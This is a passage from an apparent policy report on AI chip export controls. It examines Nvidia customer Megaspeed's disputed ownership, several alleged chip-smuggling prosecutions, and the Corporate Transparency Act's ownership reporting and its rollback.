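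The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023, the same month that James Tan's company bought Megaspeed. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale.

The earlier sale probably mattered more under the test than the November sale, because it removed 7Road as the parent company. Ownership by a Chinese individual through an offshore company would not necessarily have failed the test. The November sale, whose timing looks suspicious, removed a Chinese shareholder, which later allowed Nvidia to say that Megaspeed had none.

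In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) also used corporate records to connect Megaspeed to what TIME calls "historical" Chinese state investment. If both 2023 sales were genuine, the state investors in 7Road kept no stake in Megaspeed.

### The people behind the shell company

On paper, Megaspeed resembles the fictional Kelapa Servers, with an operating company at the bottom, a shell above it and one person at the top. It is unclear whether James Tan is the real owner, like Mr Hu, or a nominee, like Ms Ong.

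Cheong and Lim found that he was Megaspeed's only registered director. He had started his first two businesses in 1996 and several more later, most of which had closed. A relative at his Singapore address believed he was based in China, and the New York Times placed him in Shanghai.

A human resources manager told the New York Times that he was never in Megaspeed's Singapore office. She also said that most of the firm's directors were based in China and that she had met few of them. The register listed only one director, so the others may have been directors of subsidiaries, or people who ran the business without a registered post.

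Alice Huang seems to have been one of those people. Megaspeed listed her as managing director in its paperwork for its first eight months, then removed her. But according to the Department of Justice (2026), US agents who inspected the company in June 2025 interviewed her as its chief executive. Before joining Megaspeed, she had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

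None of this proves that James Tan is a nominee. A Singaporean can live in Shanghai, own a company in Singapore and hire a Chinese manager to run it. But Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, and its later imports cost about 800 times that amount. Neither Megaspeed nor James Tan has publicly explained where the money came from.

Some of Megaspeed's funding may have come from Alibaba, the Chinese internet group. Cheong and Liang (2026) reported a financing link between the two companies in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Bloomberg had already identified Alibaba as a major customer of Megaspeed. If Alibaba lent Megaspeed money, its position would resemble that of Ms Zhao, the lender in the Langsat example, and the terms of the financing would matter more than the share register.

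In its September 2026 report, C4ADS cautiously describes a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that "may have ties" to China. Its findings are not independent of the New York Times article, because the reporters used C4ADS analysis along with two commercial databases, WireScreen and Sayari.

Senator Cotton's office (2025) was less careful, calling 7Road a "Chinese government-owned" company when it asked for an investigation of Megaspeed. The New York Times had reported only that governments were among 7Road's owners, without giving the size of their stakes.

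Many of the addresses in the records are also unhelpful. Reporters looking for Megaspeed and its related companies found:

- an accounting firm at the address of James Tan's shell company, where staff did not know how to reach him
- an interior design firm at the address that Swiftdata has used since April 2026
- a run-down shopfront with a construction company's sign at the shipping address of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

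Many small companies list an accounting firm's address, so that means little, but a false home address would be more serious. EconoTimes' *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the only officer of Megaspeed's US and Australian affiliates gave a shop in the Australian town of Seymour as his home. If he never lived there, two registries accepted an address that a single visit could have disproved.

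### The purchases

Megaspeed set up Speedmatrix in early 2024. The New York Times found trade records of more than 200 shipments, worth nearly $2 billion, to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. One on 27 June 2024 contained $25.4 million of servers with Nvidia H800 chips. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of equipment in the first three months and roughly as much again over the next nine.

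These shipments account for less than half of Bloomberg's $4.6 billion total, which also includes imports into Indonesia and covers a longer period. C4ADS dates the same total from 2022, when 7Road still owned Megaspeed, but the large shipments with known dates all came after James Tan's company took over. Crypto News Navigator, an aggregator that drew on Bloomberg's article, put most of the purchases in the six weeks before a date in May. If that was May 2025, much of the equipment missing from the New York Times count probably arrived that spring.

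Most of the chips in the Speedmatrix shipments came from Aivres, a server company in California. WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2023. Legal experts told the New York Times that Aivres could still buy Nvidia's chips freely because it is a US company. The Affiliates Rule would not have changed this, since it covers only foreign companies.

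This complicates proposals that make the seller responsible for checking owners. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, Aivres, whose own parent was on the Entity List, would have attested to Speedmatrix's ownership for most of these shipments. If an attestation had been false or careless, US prosecutors would at least have had a company within their jurisdiction to pursue. But BIS would have needed to know who owned the seller, as well as the buyer, to judge how far to trust the attestation.

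### Denials and open investigations

In September 2024, a BIS official visited a Malaysian data centre used by Megaspeed and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Smugglers sometimes show inspectors boxed equipment before shipping it elsewhere, but unopened boxes could also mean that a new data centre was behind schedule. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

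Nvidia disputes this. It told reporters in 2025 that it had visited the sites several times, accounted for all the chips and found no evidence of diversion. It described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud business with a parent headquartered outside China and "no China shareholders".

By then Nvidia had apparently stopped supplying the company. The Department of Justice says Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after BIS investigators asked for its sales records. When the New York Times asked in October why Megaspeed had not ordered anything for months, Nvidia did not explain. It kept checking Megaspeed's sites, and in December 2025 promised further visits, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

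Megaspeed denies breaking any export rules. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company announced it had hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. Megaspeed, not Nvidia, ordered this census, which is the inventory audit in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

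The census could show whether chips are missing, but it will not show who owns Megaspeed. It will also have to trace any equipment Megaspeed moved after losing space at a Malaysian site. The site's operator told lenders in February that another company had taken over Megaspeed's 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*.

As far as is publicly known, the official investigations were still open in early December 2026. BIS started its inquiry in 2024, and the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. According to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026), the New York Times reported in November that the Commerce Department had halted its own inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The Commerce and Justice Departments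 responded eight days later with a joint statement meant to correct "inaccurate information" but did not say which reports were wrong.

Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of local law. They questioned Alice Huang in 2025 and restricted her travel. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November 2026 that the investigation was continuing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed in the United States.

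Malaysia's position has hardened since 2025, when its trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations. By 13 November 2026, the ministry was working with customs officials to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). The journalist Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that the ministry also denied having cleared Megaspeed and described its earlier visits to the data centres as routine.

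BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, before these inquiries had finished. Exporters now need a licence to send it anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place.

The seven companies on the new list include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, which CNBC identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. BIS did not list James Tan or Alice Huang.

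The listing may not cover the whole group either. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries, and at most four of them can be among the listed companies. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an unlisted subsidiary is not restricted just because Megaspeed owns it.

### What a truthful filing would have changed

A truthful filing in 2024 or 2025 would have depended on facts that are still in dispute. There are four main possibilities:

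| If this was the real arrangement | A truthful filing would have named | Licence needed to ship to Malaysia? |
|---|---|---|
| James Tan owned Megaspeed for himself | James Tan | Probably not |
| He held it for a Chinese individual | That person, with him as nominee | Probably not |
| He held it for a Chinese company | That company and any individual owners | Yes |
| A Chinese company only lent it money or rented its chips | James Tan, and the lender's controllers if the loan gave them control | Probably not |

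Disclosure would have mattered most in the third row's case. If the disclosure had been truthful, BIS could have refused the licence, and the seller could no longer have claimed that it knew of no Chinese parent. But since the sales went ahead without licences, telling the truth would have meant admitting that they were illegal. James Tan, or whoever signed for Megaspeed, would have had a strong reason to lie, so the practical benefit would have been a signed false statement for prosecutors to use.

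The answer in the first two rows could change if BIS treated Megaspeed or its parent as headquartered in China because its owner ran it from there. James Tan was reportedly in Shanghai. A filing that gave only his name and nationality would have looked reassuring, but his place of residence would have given BIS a reason to ask where the company was really run.

If the filings had simply repeated the ownership in Singapore's records, they would have given the same answer for each large group of purchases:

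| Purchases | Owner on the filing | Licence because of that owner? | What BIS knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion, June to about September 2024 | James Tan | No | It inspected the Malaysian site in September |
| Next $1 billion or so, to June 2025 | James Tan | No | It had seen the boxed equipment |
| Other imports, dates uncertain | Probably James Tan | No | It depends on the dates |

For these shipments, a filing would have added little to what BIS could already look up. By June 2024, BIS could have learned from Singapore's company records that Megaspeed was formerly called 7Road International, had recently changed hands and had James Tan as its director. Singapore's separate register of controllers might name a hidden owner, but it is closed to the public and relies on what companies report.

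A filing could still have alerted BIS sooner. If one had arrived with the June 2024 shipment and BIS had looked into 7Road immediately, the agency might have inspected the site before the first $1 billion of equipment was delivered. But BIS opened its investigation in 2024 anyway, and Megaspeed received about another $1 billion of equipment after the September inspection, so a lack of information about the registered owner was not the main obstacle to stopping those later purchases.

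BIS eventually listed Megaspeed on the basis of risk alone, more than two years after the first inspection, and could have done so earlier. It may have held back to avoid alerting Megaspeed to the investigation, or because its evidence in 2024 was weaker.

Asking who controlled Megaspeed would probably have revealed more than asking who owned its shares. If Alice Huang was running the company in 2024, a truthful answer would have named her, even though the company had removed her as managing director. BIS could then have found her earlier role at a fund that had invested in 7Road, and that connection would have been a good reason to ask whether the 2023 sales were genuine.

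The November 2026 rule would cover much of this business regardless of who owns it. If 1 percent of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were at one site serving such customers, and each were as fast as an H100, together they would have nearly twice the computing power that triggers the data-centre requirement.

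## What an ownership filing would have shown in the front-company cases

Megaspeed's ownership is still in dispute, but in other cases federal prosecutors say messages and bank records show who was behind a purchase. These cases make it possible to compare the company that placed the order, its owner and the customer it allegedly bought for. Prosecutors announced at least five of them between November 2025 and October 2026, and by 8 December 2026 had charged 15 people. Two have pleaded guilty, and the charges against the others remain allegations.

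| Case | Buyer of record | Its owner on paper | Alleged real customer | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Janford, in Florida | Mathew Ho, a US citizen, and Tony Li, a Chinese national | Unnamed buyers in China | Agents arrested four people in November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Hao Global, in Texas, among others | Alan Hao Hsu ran it | Customers in mainland China and Hong Kong | Hsu has pleaded guilty; two others face charges |
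| Super Micro | "Company-1", in Southeast Asia; for one order, a Japanese company | Not stated for either | Customers in China, and Megaspeed | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Georgia | Two companies in Thailand | Not stated | Buyers in China | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Earthmade, in California | Greg Lui | Buyers in China | Agents arrested Lui in October 2026 |

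### American companies with visible owners

Janford Realtor never did any property business, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Ho and Li owned and controlled the company, and both lived in the United States. Prosecutors allege that it exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped a further export of ten supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s.

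A truthful ownership filing would have named Ho and Li, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the sale. Li's nationality might have prompted a question, but the headquarters test does not depend on a shareholder's citizenship. The company's name was a better clue because it suggested an estate agency, which would have little use for supercomputers.

The filing might have been more useful for connecting orders. Fortune (2025) reported that the group also bought through another American company, which the indictment does not name. If Ho or Li owned that company too, BIS could have linked the purchases, as it could have with Mr Hu's five invented buyers. If a third person owned it, the owners' names would not have revealed the connection.

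Operation Gatekeeper was a similar but larger case. The network exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. One buyer was Hao Global, which the US attorney in the case called "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources" (quoted in Dennis (2026), *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Here too, a truthful filing would probably have named someone who could lawfully own an American company.

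The other two Gatekeeper defendants are a Canadian who ran an IT company in Virginia and a Chinese national who owned a technology company in New York. Prosecutors allege that each conspired separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of an AI company in mainland China. Neither of those firms needed to hold shares in the defendants' companies to do this, so a complete ownership filing could leave both unmentioned.

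Earthmade Computer looks more like a working business. It advertises servers on its website, and its owner, Greg Lui, used his own name. An FBI official alleged that Lui sold the technology to the Chinese government (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Lui allegedly sent one order of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, to Malaysia (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). An alleged accomplice later told an official there that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

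All of these fronts were American, which is a problem for proposals that focus on foreign buyers. A sale between two companies inside the United States is not an export, so neither Janford nor its Alabama supplier had to file an export declaration when Janford got the chips. The first filing was due when Janford, by then the exporter, sent the chips abroad. A form about the foreign buyer's owners would have covered a company in Malaysia or Thailand, and prosecutors say the contracts showing customers there were fake.

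To get the names of Ho and Li, BIS would have to ask exporters who their owners are or collect reports on sales inside the United States. Asking exporters would work only if they declared the goods correctly, though it seems easy to do because they already identify themselves in the export declaration. In Gatekeeper, the defendants allegedly described the chips as other products, and an exporter doing that would not file an ownership form for controlled chips.

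Janford also shows the risk of relying on the seller to check the customer's owners. Prosecutors have charged Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company supplied the chips, as a member of the conspiracy. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, a supplier in his position could have been the one attesting that it had verified those owners.

### The Super Micro case

That problem is much larger in the Super Micro case. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server builder and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed its Taiwan office. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of these servers allegedly went to China within a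 few weeks in April and May 2025.

Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1" and do not say who owned it. Its executives and the defendants allegedly produced false records showing that Company-1 would use the servers itself.

As the purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

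Knowing who owned Company-1 would probably have made little difference to a sale that senior people at the seller wanted to complete. The compliance staff already had good reason to investigate, because the orders were too large for the buyer's apparent capacity. Avellar and Grunewald's independent auditors might have helped more, if BIS accredited them and the sales side could not choose which ones came.

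Ownership plays a larger role in a new indictment that prosecutors unsealed on 8 December 2026. It adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used his own companies as a front to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that one of the companies he owns and runs develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

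A truthful filing from one of Shao's companies would have named him, and a search for his other businesses might have turned up the missile work. No other owner named in the five cases would have given BIS such an obvious reason to worry. But the filing would have had to reach BIS by a route Liaw did not control, because he was allegedly exchanging messages with Shao about the orders.

Super Micro put Megaspeed on a compliance hold around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

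Sceptics of disclosure predict that when a check blocks one company, the buyer will find another, and this case is close to that. Unless Shao or Megaspeed owned part of the Japanese company or controlled it, an accurate list of its owners would have mentioned neither. Asking the company whom it was buying for would have been more relevant. However, the standard forms already ask for the end user in some transactions, and prosecutors allege that defendants in this case lied about who that was.

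The new indictment also refers to an unnamed "Owner-1", whose description appears to match Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Singapore's records have pointed to James Tan as the owner since November 2023. Prosecutors may believe Huang still owned the company after that date, or the label may refer only to her earlier ownership. They have not accused her of wrongdoing, and Megaspeed is not a defendant.

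Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Sun pleaded guilty in October, while Chang and Shao remain fugitives.

### The Thai companies in the Georgia case

In the Georgia case, the named buyers may have had nothing to do with the orders. The Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* alleges that three men used the names of Thai companies to try to buy servers for China. One of them, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a California hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. English signed a certificate that the servers were not destined for China, and later paid more than $20 million towards them.

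The order began to fail when English asked the seller to add his two associates to an email discussion about a compliance review. The seller noticed that one of them, Stanley Yi Zheng, had a company in China, and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was included. The chipmaker then tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. English tried again in April 2024 with a second Thai company, ordering 500 servers and signing another certificate, but that sale also failed.

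Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the case showed its due diligence worked well. That seems fair for these two orders. People caught the problem without an ownership form, by noticing who was on an email and trying to confirm that the customer was real.

An accurate ownership filing could have made the order look better by naming a real Thai businessperson. The filing would have helped if the seller also had to contact that person directly, because an owner who had never heard of the order could have said so. A form that English filled in and signed himself would have lacked this safeguard. In a group chat, he allegedly wrote that weeks earlier he had faked the details the seller wanted about his company, its customers and its revenue.

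The two signed certificates did not deter English, if the allegations are true, but they gave prosecutors two specific statements to prove false. An ownership declaration might work in much the same way.

### Who paid

In several of these cases, the money pointed towards the alleged customer more clearly than the ownership did:

- Janford's group received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China.
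- Hsu, of Hao Global, received more than $50 million that came from China.
- Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024.
- Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed and its customers.

In an earlier case that fits the same pattern, prosecutors in August 2025 charged two Chinese nationals who allegedly used their California company, ALX Solutions, to export chips through Singapore and Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster, ALX received about $1 million from a company in China, and more from elsewhere in mainland China and Hong Kong, while the supposed end users paid nothing. ALX's founders formed the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips.

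This supports adding a question about who provides the money, whatever shareholding threshold BIS chooses for owners. That question would have been relevant to Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade, even though the owners' names were not. The answer could also be easier to check than ownership, because a bank keeps its own record of a transfer, while the only record of a private agreement with a nominee may be the parties' own copy.

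Sellers would often be unable to do that checking. The transfers from China went to the front companies, so an honest supplier might have seen only an ordinary payment from an American customer. The front company's own bank was better placed to check. Morrison Foerster advises banks to look for payers that do not match the listed end users, and for new companies that start making large international payments soon after a rule changes. Even the bank might trace only part of the chain. Earthmade's payments came from Malaysia, so they led to the next middlemen and not to a buyer in China.

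### Cases and dollars

This section sorts the five cases by what a truthful filing would have shown. The sorting favours disclosure because it assumes that the form covered whichever company ordered from the supplier, even one inside the United States. A "forbidden owner" is one whose ownership would itself have required a licence, such as a Chinese parent company.

| What the filing would have shown | Cases | Alleged value |
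|---|---|---|
| A forbidden owner | None identified | None |
| A lawful owner buying for a customer with no known stake | Janford, Gatekeeper, Earthmade | About $464 million |
| Nothing useful, because insiders or false papers were at work | Super Micro, Georgia | About $2.67 billion |

The second group has the most cases, but the third accounts for about 85 percent of the total value, nearly all of it from Super Micro.

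The dollar figures measure different things. The Janford figure is the money that came from China, since prosecutors gave no total value for the chips. The Gatekeeper figure includes attempted exports. The Super Micro figure covers everything Company-1 bought, and the Georgia figure is for the first order, which the seller never delivered. The two groups are almost equal if Georgia is left out and the Super Micro figure is limited to the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China. The total is then $974 million, the figure Dennis gives for four of the cases.

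The empty first row is also uncertain, because prosecutors have not said who owned Company-1, the Japanese company or the Thai companies, and any of them could have a Chinese parent. If one of the companies that Shao used had its headquarters in China, its orders would have needed a licence, and part of the Super Micro case would belong in the first row.

A narrower rule might require a form that covered only the foreign buyer, and only when exporters declared controlled chips. All five cases would then probably fall into the last group, because the paperwork either named a false foreign customer or misdescribed the goods. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of disclosure, in which BIS adds an owner field to the existing export forms.

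BIS's new five-country licence requirement would now apply to several routes in these cases that ran through Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, if the exporter declared the chips correctly. It would not apply to the order through Japan, so a separate ownership form would add more there.

### The schemes missing from the count

These are only the schemes that investigators detected, and the sample is biased. American prosecutors find it easiest to charge people they can arrest and to get records from US companies, which may be why three of the five cases involve American fronts. A Malaysian company with no American employees or bank accounts that bought from a foreign reseller would be less likely to end up in a US court.

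Buyers with a forbidden owner may be underrepresented for another reason. If buyers aren't asked about their owners on a standard form, investigators are less likely to discover that a Chinese company secretly owns one. Finding no such case among five prosecutions is therefore weak evidence that these buyers are rare. Relying on prosecutions could also make disclosure look more useful than it is, because they probably leave out the most careful users of nominees, whom a form might not catch either.

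The count also leaves out prosecutions abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that Singapore had charged an executive, a Chinese national, over questionable purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips. At the approximate prices per server in the Georgia and Earthmade cases, $227,000 and $281,000, the servers would cost between $208 million and $258 million. If the buyer turned out to have a lawful owner acting for someone else, the second group's total would rise by about half.

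C4ADS avoided some of this bias by starting from trade data and Chinese government records instead of criminal investigations. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 3 percent of the $510 million in the Super Micro case.

The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one server. If BIS required ownership filings only for large orders, to spare honest companies the paperwork, it would probably miss shipments like these. Whether that matters depends on how many there are, and C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the true volume because it could count only chips explicitly mentioned in the available records.

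C4ADS also counted purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, which bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for about $1.7 million, or $30,000 each. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were a small part of much larger contracts and came through what C4ADS calls "uncredentialed companies".

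An American ownership filing would be unlikely to name such a university, because the university is the final customer and need not own any of the companies in the supply chain. But if a Chinese procurement record named a supplier, BIS could search the ownership filings of foreign chip buyers for that company and its owners. A match would link the foreign buyer to the university through a route that neither set of records shows in full.

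## What the United States learned from ownership reporting

In January 2024, the US Treasury began collecting reports on who owns most American companies under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 it exempted more than 99 percent of the companies that were supposed to file, though the Act is still law. Two other programmes are closer to what chip buyers would file. One is a series of orders that made title insurers name the people behind certain home purchases, and the other is a rule that makes banks identify the owners of their business customers.

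### How Congress designed the Act

American companies form under state law, and most states ask little about who owns them. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), an audit of the Corporate Transparency Act's exemptions, notes that Delaware does not collect the names of a limited liability company's members, who are its owners, or its managers. A foreigner can generally form a company the same way a resident can. Congress passed the Act in January 2021 to give investigators one place to look up who owns a company.

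The Act covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar businesses created by filing a document with a state or tribal office. It also covered foreign companies registered to do business in a state. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act, expected about 32.6 million companies to report.

Each company had to give the full name, date of birth and address of every beneficial owner, along with the number and an image of the owner's passport or similar document. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to identify whoever filed the papers to create them. All companies had to report later changes and certify that their reports were true, correct and complete.

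The system depended heavily on that certification. If Kelapa Servers had been an American company, a copy of Ms Ong's passport would have shown that she existed, but not that she held the shares for Mr Hu.

A person who wilfully filed a false report, or wilfully failed to file, faced a civil penalty of up to $500 a day before inflation adjustments, a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison. Congress set heavier criminal penalties for disclosing the data without permission, with a fine of up to $250,000 and up to five years in prison.

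Congress exempted 23 kinds of organisation from ownership reporting, including banks, insurers, charities and accounting firms. Most were already regulated, and Congress assumed that their regulators would know who owned them. GAO found this largely true, with gaps. Regulators generally collect some information about owners, but their forms rarely use the term "beneficial owner". A charity's annual tax return may list an organisation as its trustee, and so name no person who controls the charity.

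FinCEN exempted a subsidiary of an exempt organisation only if such organisations controlled or owned all of it. Otherwise an outsider could have bought part of the subsidiary and gone unreported because its co-owner was exempt. BIS would need a similar limit if it excused the subsidiaries of approved chip buyers from naming their owners.

The database was never public. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), an audit of how FinCEN shares the data, the Act lets federal agencies use it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement. State, local and tribal police and certain regulators can also get access, and foreign authorities can request data through a US agency. A bank may look up a customer with the customer's consent. BIS's enforcement arm seems to qualify, but every agency first has to sign an agreement with FinCEN and show that it can protect the data.

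### Court orders and the exemption of American companies

Opponents argued that Congress had no power to demand the reports because regulating companies was the states' job. Lower courts were divided. A federal judge in Alabama ruled against the Act in 2024 but blocked it only for the people who had sued. A judge in Oregon refused to block it, finding that the challengers were unlikely to win, as Bloomberg Law's *Oregon Business Owners Appeal Corporate Transparency Challenge* (2024) reported.

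Two judges in Texas then blocked the reporting requirement nationwide. The first ruled on 3 December 2024, four weeks before the deadline for companies formed before 2024, and the second on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court suspended the first order on 23 January while the government appealed, and the second judge suspended his own on 18 February. FinCEN gave most companies until 21 March to file.

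No nationwide court order now blocked the Act, but political support was weak. The House of Representatives had voted unanimously to delay the deadlines, according to Miller Chevalier's *Key Takeaways Regarding FinCEN's Interim Final Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Rule* (2025). On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies. Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered in a state still had to report, but they could leave out any owner who was a US person.

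The Treasury could make this exemption without Congress. The Act lets it exempt any class of companies if it finds, with the written agreement of the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. Congress probably did not expect the Treasury to use this power on nearly every company the Act covered. Open Ownership (2025), a non-profit that promotes ownership transparency, argued that in twenty years of debate Congress had never seriously considered a widespread exemption for domestic companies.

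The Treasury's two main reasons were that most of the companies were small, honest businesses burdened by the reports, and that foreign companies posed a greater risk. It also noted that banks would still ask business customers who owned them. GAO found no analysis in the rule to support the claim that reports from American companies would not be highly useful. It added that foreigners can own American companies, so where a company was formed is a poor guide to who owns it. GAO recommended that the Treasury look for ways to fill the gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

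The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed the Alabama decision against the Act in 2025, but by then most companies no longer had to report. More than two dozen Republican state attorneys general have since asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

FinCEN made the exemption permanent in a rule that took effect on 14 August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information US persons have already reported, according to the Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The deletion is legally doubtful. In *Shall Be Maintained*, the blogger davidlopezkurtz quotes a provision of the Act under which FinCEN must keep the required information for at least five years after a company ceases to exist. FinCEN could reply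 that the Act no longer requires the information.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already begun deleting. American companies remain exempt for now but may have to report again if the states win.

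New York's ownership law for limited liability companies, which took effect in January 2026, borrowed the federal definition of a reporting company, so FinCEN's exemption narrowed the state law too. The law now applies only to companies formed abroad, and Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026) warns that further federal changes could alter it again. If BIS wants to use the Act's definition of a beneficial owner, it would be safer to copy the wording into its own rules than to refer to FinCEN's.

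### What the reports cost and who read them

FinCEN estimated that first reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in staff time in the first year and $3.3 billion in each later year, as new companies formed. Updates would add $1.0 billion in the first year and $2.3 billion in each later year. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* puts the two-year total at nearly $30 billion and more than 150 million hours.

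The $21.7 billion works out to an average of about $670 per company, but FinCEN expected the cost to vary with a company's structure. It estimated that a company with a simple structure would need 90 minutes and spend about $80, while one with a complex structure would need almost 11 hours and spend about $2,600. These figures are all forecasts, because FinCEN did not measure what companies spent.

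FinCEN estimated that companies had already incurred about 40 percent of the expected first-year cost, or roughly $9 billion, before it exempted them. The exemption would save about $9 billion a year from then on. The remaining reports, from foreign companies, would cost about $22.5 million a year.

By March 2026 the database held 16.4 million reports, only about 15,000 of them from foreign companies. Few investigators could search it. FinCEN gave six law enforcement agencies access in a pilot programme, and they ran 3,724 searches from June 2024 to March 2026. More than a fifth of those searches took place in September 2024.

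That works out at about $2.4 million of paperwork for each search. The ratio is not a fair measure of the Act, because the lawsuits and the exemption interrupted the programme before most agencies could join it. GAO also counted the searches without assessing what they led to, and a single search can be very valuable if it leads to a breakthrough in a case. But the companies bore most of the cost at the start, while investigators were still waiting for access.

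In August 2025, FinCEN was processing requests from 22 more federal agencies for access to its ownership database. By the end of March 2026, it had completed an agreement with only one of them, a Treasury office that deals with investment security. Three of the original six agencies had left the pilot by then, including the FBI, whose agreement expired in February. BIS was never among the six, so an export investigator who wanted an owner's name from the database would have needed help from an agency that had access, such as Homeland Security Investigations.

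### Three chip buyers

Even at its broadest, the Act would have been little help with most foreign chip buyers. The table applies it to three companies that qualify for none of the original 23 exemptions.

| Buyer | Before March 2025 | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company, not registered in any US state | Not covered | Not covered |
| US company with foreign owners | Had to report all its beneficial owners | Not covered |
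| Foreign company registered in a US state | Had to report all its beneficial owners | Must report only those who are not US persons |

The Singapore company falls outside the Act because buying American goods does not count as registering to do business in a state. The same is true of Kelapa and most of the buyers in Southeast Asia that BIS worries about, so the March 2025 change made no difference to them.

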